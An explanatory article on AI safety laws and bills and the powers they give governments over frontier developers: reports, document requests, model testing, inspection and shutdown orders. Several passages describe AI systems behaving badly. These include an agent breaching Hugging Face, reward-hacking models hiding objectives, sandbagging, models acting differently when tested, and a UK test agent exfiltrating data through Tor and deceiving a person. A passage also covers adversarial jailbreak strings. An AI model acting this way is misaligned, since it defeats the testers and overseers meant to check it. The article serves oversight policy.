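# Government powers over AI developers: access, inspection and intervention in AI safety law

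## The powers at issue and the laws that contain them

AI safety laws set rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Many of the rules require a company to take steps such as writing a safety plan or reporting a serious accident. The same laws may also give public authorities powers over the company. Depending on the country, officials may be able to demand internal documents, test a model before its release, inspect the premises where staff develop and run it, or order the developer to switch it off.

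Lawmakers took up the subject in earnest in 2023, the year after the release of ChatGPT, and a rough agreement has since formed about what developers should do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills and the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice. All nine would have a developer write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce the risks of its models. The government's powers vary widely across the laws and bills of 2026, from reading a developer's reports to shutting down its model.

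### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a very long calculation that turns text, images or other data into an answer through multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The developer sets them by training the model, which means running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights step by step until the output improves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, similarly defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how input becomes output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and, with some further training, remove its safeguards.

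A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Laws need a more precise definition, and legislators have set different thresholds. The FRONTIER Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations and, as CSIS notes, also lets regulators designate smaller models directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) instead applies where the computing used to develop a system would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

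The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or Secure AI Act, covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It sets no numerical threshold. This definition comes closest to what legislators worry about, but it is the hardest to apply, because someone has to test a model to learn what it can do, whereas a developer can add up its own computing costs. The bill leaves a new federal board to work out how to do the testing.

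Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. It usually happens on computers that the developer owns or rents. A customer sends a request over the internet and gets the answer back, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. API access lets a customer use the model without holding its weights or seeing its code. Some developers publish their weights and can then no longer turn off every copy.

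An outsider with API access can learn a good deal about a model by querying it, but the developer knows far more. It knows what data went into training, how the model behaved before engineers added safeguards, what internal tests found and how staff use unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Customers therefore could not have examined the model beforehand. A government that wants to know about such a system must either rely on the developer to volunteer the information or have a legal means of getting it.

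### Powers, duties and engineering mandates

A power is something a public authority may lawfully do to a developer, while a duty is something the developer must do whether or not anybody asks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that has good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred has a duty to report it within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce has the power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but that power has no effect until the Secretary uses it.

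In practice, developers' duties and government powers depend on each other. Officials who receive a required report cannot easily tell whether it is complete unless they can demand the underlying records. A power to suspend a model is of little use if officials never learn of the danger. Some provisions are hard to classify as either a duty or a power. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, which is a private body, and to open their records, systems and staff to it. The government itself could license the verifier, order an extra assessment at any time and read the unredacted results.

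An engineering mandate is a duty to build or keep a technical feature. The clearest example is shutdown capability. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the means to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or turn the whole system off. A separate part of the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take those steps. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also separates the two, describing the technical requirement and then saying that the act "also authorizes" the department to order a slowdown or shutdown.

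The phrase "kill switch" blurs the difference between a company's ability to shut down a system quickly and an official's right to order a shutdown. Either can exist without the other. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a shutdown requirement. A CSIS comparison that ran to June 2026 found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had kept it. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, revived the idea at the federal level in July 2026.

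### Five powers, from reports to orders

The least intrusive power is to receive reports. The developer writes the report and usually decides whether an event was serious enough to need one, so the authority learns only what the developer has noticed and chosen to describe. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice vary the deadline with the severity of the event. Reports can also cover a developer's internal activity. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to submit a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally at least every three months.

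A power to demand documents lets officials, rather than the developer, choose what the government sees. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security subpoena documents and sworn testimony. Officials could then compare a published safety plan with the emails and test results behind it. But they would have to know roughly what to ask for, and they could not obtain results from a test the developer never ran.

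Testing the model avoids that problem because the authority generates its own evidence. How much it learns depends on its level of access. A tester with ordinary API access sees what a customer sees, while one who holds the weights can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and examine what remains. The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The US government already tests models without any such power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements for pre-deployment access with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are voluntary, so a developer can stop providing access.

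Inspection lets officials check on site who can copy the model weights, whether the company has put its written security measures in place, and what it runs internally. South Korea's AI Basic Act lets officials enter a company's premises and examine its records. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for on-site inspection more narrowly, as one way to confirm that a company has obeyed a shutdown order.

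The power to order restrictions on a model is the most intrusive, because it changes what the company may do as well as what the government knows. An order can stop short of a full shutdown by blocking one group of users, disabling one capability or slowing the system down. An order could also go beyond taking a product off the market. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development and its use inside the company.

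This ranking is only approximate. Many developers would rather let inspectors into an office for a day than give their weights to an intelligence agency. An authority with a strong power may also lack the weaker ones. The Secretary of Commerce, for example, would depend heavily on developers' reports and on the private verifiers for evidence to support a suspension. The verifiers must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

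### Four questions to ask of any power

Some powers are triggered on a fixed occasion, as with the Secure AI Act's 21 days before release, and others only after something has gone wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act permits an order once a "covered incident" has occurred. This can be unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or a system resisting a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The FRONTIER Act instead applies when there is a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

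The wording of a trigger can exclude the event that prompted the law. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but that breach began inside a test. The bill leaves open whether an attack that starts in a test and ends on another company's servers counts as outside testing.

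A power may cover only products on sale, or it may extend to unreleased models and altered copies of a model. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer the system to others and already earn substantial revenue from it, so it would not cover a developer that kept its first powerful model entirely in-house. The FRONTIER Act expressly includes internal use.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $10 million per violation per day, plus criminal liability for wilful violations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author. Thirty days of defiance could therefore cost up to $600 million under the first bill and, for a single violation, up to $300 million under the second. The Secure AI Act sets a minimum penalty of $100,000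 a day, or $3 million for the same period. To remedy a breach under that bill, a developer must withdraw the model as well as grant the access it withheld.

Courts can review orders under both House bills. According to the summary of the FRONTIER Act, a developer can also ask for a fast administrative hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must first obey. It can ask the department to reconsider, but the request does not pause the order, and it fails if the department does not respond within five days.

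### The laws and bills in December 2026

The strongest powers in the American texts are all in bills that Congress has not passed. The state laws rely mainly on reporting and publication requirements. CSIS observes that the more demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. Stronger powers are already law elsewhere. The EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services all let an authority intervene against a provider or its service, though the Korean and Chinese rules reach far beyond frontier models. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models using access that developers grant voluntarily.

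The FRONTIER Act is the least settled of the American bills. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a hearing in November, but the bill went back for redrafting instead. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would displace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July text is therefore the only one available to analyse,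 and the powers in it may be changed or dropped.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. The Secure AI Act has not advanced since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

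| Law or bill | Jurisdiction | Responsible authority | Strongest power | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | AI Office of the European Commission, for general-purpose AI models | Calling for a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusal | In force; enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | California | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Receiving reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
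| RAISE Act | New York | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Receiving reports | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | State authorities | Receiving reports, alongside a duty to use outside evaluators | Approved by June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Department of Commerce | Emergency order suspending development, deployment or internal use | In House committees; rewrite under way, no new text by late November |
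| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | United States | Department of Homeland Security | Emergency order to slow, suspend or shut down a system | In House Homeland Security Committee |
| Secure AI Act (S. 5061) | United States | NSA for access; Attorney General for enforcement | Access to the model, including weights, before release | In Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Inspecting premises and ordering a company to stop or correct a violation | In force since 22 January 2026 |
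| Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | China | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Ordering a provider to suspend its service | In force since 15 August 2023 |

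## Reports and documents that authorities can require

California, New York and Illinois have each listed events that a frontier developer must report to the state, whether or not an official asks. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can choose which documents to request from a developer and which questions to ask, and it can fine the company for failing to answer. State attorneys general in the US can also demand documents, but they rely on older laws and usually need a court to enforce the demand if a company refuses.

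### Incidents that developers must report

The three state laws share most of their wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, followed the structure of the California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

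All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same way. The term covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including theft or tampering, that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

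The laws set the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The injury requirement excludes some events officials would presumably want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. An AI agent's intrusion into another company's servers, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, would not count as loss of control unless it caused physical injury. It might count as deception, but only if the model had deceived its own developer and the other conditions were met.

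The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. New York gives them 72 hours to tell a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and the report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter as much as the deadline's length. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company still investigating internally could argue that it had not yet discovered one. New York nearly adopted California's terms. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had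 proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place, before legislators negotiated the stricter version.

If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require it to give warning within 24 hours. The warning must go to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as a police force or public safety agency, so the office that handles AI reports may not be the first to find out.

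The incident reports can be short, giving the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms must also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer may amend its report if it learns more later, but none of the laws requires it to. Officials must review the reports, but the laws set out no procedure for investigating further. New York comes closest, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting rules, including rules on information after an incident.

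The public will see little of this material. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, though officials can share them with other parts of government. Each state will publish anonymised totals once a year. The first are due from 1 January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by the start of 2029 in Illinois.

### Internal models and redacted documents

The laws also require developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one. But the three states do require large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

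The summaries are due every three months unless the developer follows another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can set that schedule and inform the state, while in New York and Illinois the authority has to agree to it. In all three states, officials receive the developer's summary but not the underlying assessment.

Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. None of the three states requires developers to send officials the full version automatically. The redaction rules apply to published documents and do not mention confidential incident reports.

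Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report incidents, but only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to do so. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties in California and Illinois, and New York's RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue.

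New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement naming their main owners and three contacts, one of whom must handle official inquiries. A developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for companies of this size.

### The reporting duties in the FRONTIER Act

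Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act starts from the same list of incidents but removes the injury requirement from two of them, so any unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a frontier model would be reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm at all. A federal official would therefore hear about the stolen weights in the earlier example within days, while the state agencies might never hear.

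The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* describes an earlier federal proposal that was closer to California's law, with a 15-day deadline and reports to CAISI. Both proposals shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would send that urgent report to a law enforcement agency.

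The Under Secretary could issue regulations adding to what an incident report must contain. The Under Secretary would also receive an unredacted copy of any document that a developer had redacted for publication, so officials would not have to guess whether the missing passages mattered. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident and internal-use reports.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act, section 4 (bill) |
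|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
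| Theft of weights without injury | Not reportable in itself | Not reportable in itself | Not reportable in itself | Reportable |
| Full version of redacted publications | Developer keeps it for five years | Developer keeps it for five years | Developer keeps it for five years | Developer keeps it and sends a copy to the Under Secretary |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per day |
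| Developers liable to the penalty | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | All frontier developers |

The daily penalty makes the federal bill much harsher on a company that fails to report. A report filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of any of the state laws. The attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

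All four texts mostly leave out near misses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate bill, would cover some cases in which only luck prevented serious harm, for example because a user lacked the skill or intent to cause it. Reporting these cases could give officials earlier warning than reports of actual disasters, but developers would have to judge what might have happened as well as what did.

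### Requests under Article 91

Section 4 contains no general power to demand a developer's files, but Article 91 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission that power over providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls it the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office cannot assess compliance without reliable information about a model and its training.

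Before the Commission sends a binding request for information, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, in which staff can find out what records the developer holds. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Article 91 sets no standard deadline, so the Commission could allow a few days for a single test report and much longer for a full technical file.

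The developer then has to supply the information. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for anything they leave out or get wrong. If the information is not enough to assess compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

A request can cover the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, which describes how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. For a model with systemic risk, it can also cover records of how the provider assessed and reduced that risk. The Commission may ask for any additional information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. This wording is broad enough to include internal correspondence about a test, although the Commission would have to explain how the correspondence relates to compliance. The scientific panel, a group of independent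 experts that advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to obtain information for the panel's work.

In May 2026, before the Commission could enforce its requests, Christoph argued that its first choices would shape how seriously developers took the code of practice. The Commission could begin by asking every signatory to show how it was meeting its commitments, which he said would make requests routine and expose gaps early. He thought waiting for a specific failure would instead suggest to developers that the Commission meant to react to problems rather than look for them.

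Christoph cites Commission guidelines under which companies that have not signed the code will receive more requests and have to provide more detail. He identifies Meta as the most prominent developer that had not signed. For models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has less to enforce against these older models for now.

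### Fines under Article 101

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover of T, the ceiling is therefore:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that, the fixed sum applies. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover, because 3% would be only €6 million. At a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. Christoph calculates that the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. In California, the maximum for a single violation is $1 million, even for a company of that size.

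The same maximum fine applies to a company that ignores an information request or gives a misleading answer. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for withholding information, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, the lower rate would reduce the maximum fine from €600 million to €200 million.

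If hiding documents carried a smaller maximum fine than the violation they revealed, a company in serious breach might do better to hide them. With the same maximum for both, it gains no such advantage. The actual fines could still differ, because the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of each infringement.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must also find that it acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings with the provider and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can still penalise a refusal by its own decision, whereas an American attorney general generally has to go to court.

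### Subpoenas from state attorneys general

None of the three state AI laws contains its own subpoena power. An attorney general who doubts a developer's report has to rely on other state laws to demand the records behind it.

California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena documents and testimony when they investigate possible violations of laws within their jurisdiction. They can do this before filing a lawsuit. SB 53 puts the attorney general in charge of enforcement, so this power would probably cover an inquiry into a missing incident report. The attorney general could, for instance, demand the company's security logs and the messages in which staff discussed whether to report.

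The New York attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. A pattern of misleading safety statements would fit that wording more easily than one late report. In Illinois, the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act authorizes subpoenas in investigations of unfair or deceptive conduct. That law also fits a false public claim about safety better than a failure to file a confidential report.

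A company that objects to a subpoena can refuse to comply or ask a court to narrow it. The attorney general then has to persuade a judge to enforce the demand, and the Constitution limits how broad it can be. If the company defies the judge's order, it risks punishment for contempt. The process can take months. If the attorney general sues under one of the AI laws, the state can also obtain documents under the ordinary rules of civil litigation, but it must already have enough evidence to bring a case.

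An attorney general also needs a reason to start investigating, and an employee may provide one. SB 53 and SB 315 protect staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. With an employee's tip, investigators could learn which test or meeting to ask about and write a much more precise subpoena.

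### What documents cannot show

A developer can answer every request honestly and still leave officials unaware of a serious danger if it has never tested for that danger. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon but not whether the model behaves differently when it detects monitoring. If officials demanded everything the company knew about both risks, they might receive extensive, sound results on the first but would receive nothing on the second.

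The internal-use summaries have the same limitation. State laws require a large developer to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the summary can be only as thorough as the assessment. The developer must also describe in its safety framework how it assesses this risk, and must follow that framework, but it writes the framework and chooses the tests itself.

Rules against false statements still allow a developer to publish a reassuring conclusion based on tests that were reasonable at the time but missed the problem. The three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The FRONTIER Act would penalise inaccurate statements in a transparency report only if the developer made them knowingly. These limits are sensible, since honest researchers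 will sometimes be wrong about a new technology.

Reporting duties can discourage a company from monitoring its internal models closely, because closer monitoring will find more incidents, and each one may bring a report, questions from officials and perhaps a lawsuit. The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois makes it harder for a company to delay reporting once it has troubling facts, but it doesn't help if nobody collected them. The annual audits in SB 315 should show whether a company has followed its own framework, but not necessarily whether the framework covers the right risks.

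*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's reliance on companies as a way to gather evidence in a field where they hold much of the expertise. It also argues that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Documents are most useful for checking a developer's account of its past work, including whether it ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately.

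## Government testing of models

Officials who test a model themselves can look for dangers the developer never checked for, but what they find depends on how much access they have to the model. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers largely decide how much access to give. In the EU, the Commission can set the access a developer must provide under Article 92 of the AI Act.

### The steps in an Article 92 evaluation

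The European Commission's *Article 92* page, an annotated copy of the law, gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model. The first is to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information the AI Office gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This ground covers only models with systemic risk, but the AI Office does not have to request documents first or suspect a breach. The article mentions one likely prompt, a "qualified alert", or formal warning, from the scientific panel.

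Suppose a developer states that its model gives hackers little help, but sends the Commission few details of its tests. The AI Office could test the model to check compliance. Even if the documentation were complete, the office could test the model to investigate systemic risk if the scientific panel warned that the model was finding unknown flaws in banking software.

In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative. Article 92 does not require the Board's consent, so the Board cannot veto an evaluation.

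The AI Office may then hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk. Officials who know what tools the provider's own testers use can write a more precise request for access, which could save both sides trouble. The dialogue also gives the provider some warning of what officials are looking for.

Like a request for documents, a request for access must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines. It must also give reasons. The people authorised to represent the company must then provide the access. The maximum fine is the same for both types of request.

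The European Commission can run the evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, explains how it chooses them. The Commission can invite applications and keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best testers have worked for the large developers, so this check may rule out some of the most qualified people. The provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Regulation does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

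Article 92 sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation and does not tie testing to a model's release. A provider can therefore release a model before the AI Office has tested it, or while testing continues, unless the Commission uses a separate power to stop the release.

### The access that the Commission can demand

Article 92 itself mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation is much more specific. The Commission may ask for:

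- access through an API;
- internal access;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with it.

The list is open-ended, and access can extend to everything the provider's employees have. The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If the Commission wanted to know whether customers could easily get round a safeguard, API access might be enough, and the provider could reasonably question a demand for the weights.

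In its decision, the Commission must specify the tools and components it wants and the time limit. It can also set minimum standards for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can handle at once). A test of an AI agent may need thousands of long runs, so a company that allowed only a few requests an hour could formally comply with an access order and still make the evaluation impossible. Article 2 therefore forbids technical or other constraints that would materially impede the work.

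The provider may have to switch off any logging that could record what the Commission does with the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Developers normally keep such logs, and a company that read them could learn the test questions. It might then train the model to answer those questions well, or prepare a defence before officials had reached a conclusion. Without these logs, the developer's security staff can no longer watch for security problems, so the Commission has to monitor its own tests closely.

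### What testers learn from deeper access

A tester using an API is usually testing the model together with filters and hidden instructions. If this system refuses to help write malicious code, the tester may not know whether the model lacks the skill, was trained to refuse, or produced an answer that a filter blocked. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

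The most direct comparison of API and deeper access comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever a flawed scoring system would reward, even when users would not want it. One of the flaws was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed.

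This is good evidence that deeper access can help, but it comes from one artificial model and four teams. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show how much each contributed. That matters for the EU's rules because the list in Article 2 does not name training data, so the Commission would have to rely on the list's open-ended wording or request the data under Article 91.

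With internal access, a tester may see versions of the model that customers never see. The Regulation does not define "internal access", but the company's staff may work with early versions, versions without filters and the model's full written reasoning. They also have records of how the model behaves on their own tasks. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider with only API access could not check that claim without the tasks and the system that raised the flags.

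The source code for the product around a model can show which requests go to which model, when a filter applies and whether certain accounts receive different treatment. A company could, for example, send a known tester's requests to a more cautious version. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The code would reveal a rule like that, but not what the model had learned, which is stored in the weights.

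A tester who has a model's weights can run the model privately, retrain it and calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the last technique to find strings of characters that made Vicuna, an openly available model, obey 99 out of 100 harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights they did not have. Vicuna was weak by today's standards, but the experiment shows how a tester can use weights to search systematically for failures that would take much longer to find by trial and error.

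In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues drew on this kind of work to argue that auditors also need the weights and information about how the developer built the model. Their paper reviews existing methods, so it makes a general case for deeper access without measuring how much each level adds.

A later experiment by researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere had less encouraging results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities. Another team tried to identify which ones did, using the models' answers, their internal workings or their response to further training. The answers were not enough to identify a model that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Examining the internal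 workings was more promising but still unreliable.

Retraining on even one correct example of the task recovered the hidden abilities. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. For a regulator, recovering the ability may matter more than proving that the model hid it. An official who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon needs to measure its best performance, whatever the reason for its earlier failure.

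Access to the hosting infrastructure lets officials check that they have tested the right model. A developer could hand over one set of weights and run another for its customers, perhaps by mistake after an update. A tester with access to the servers can compare the two sets and see which filters and monitoring tools are running, which officials can't do by examining the weights on their own computers.

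Being able to inspect and modify a model's internal state is useful to testers because recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that when the company suppressed the patterns inside the model that represented this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Testers who saw only its ordinary answers would have formed too favourable a view of its behaviour.

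Developers themselves say that reading a model's output is not enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls for methods of auditing a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) that examine more than its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company's system card also lists models' awareness of evaluations as a limitation of its results. A government tester with only API access would face the same problems and have fewer ways to address them.

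The six kinds of access cannot be strictly ranked from least to most revealing. Investigators can find a routing rule in the source code that they would not find in the weights, but they need the weights to run some experiments. The Commission would do best to choose access based on the danger it wants to investigate, requesting whatever combination could reveal it.

### How test conditions shaped two UK evaluations

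UK AISI's work in 2026 shows how much the conditions of a test affect its results. In July, the institute tested the cyber abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure what a capable attacker could do with the models, it gave the AI agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. The developers allow UK AISI to disable these filters because it is a trusted testing partner.

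On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute said it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so seriously without being told to. Its technical report listed five factors that might have contributed, including the disabled safeguards.

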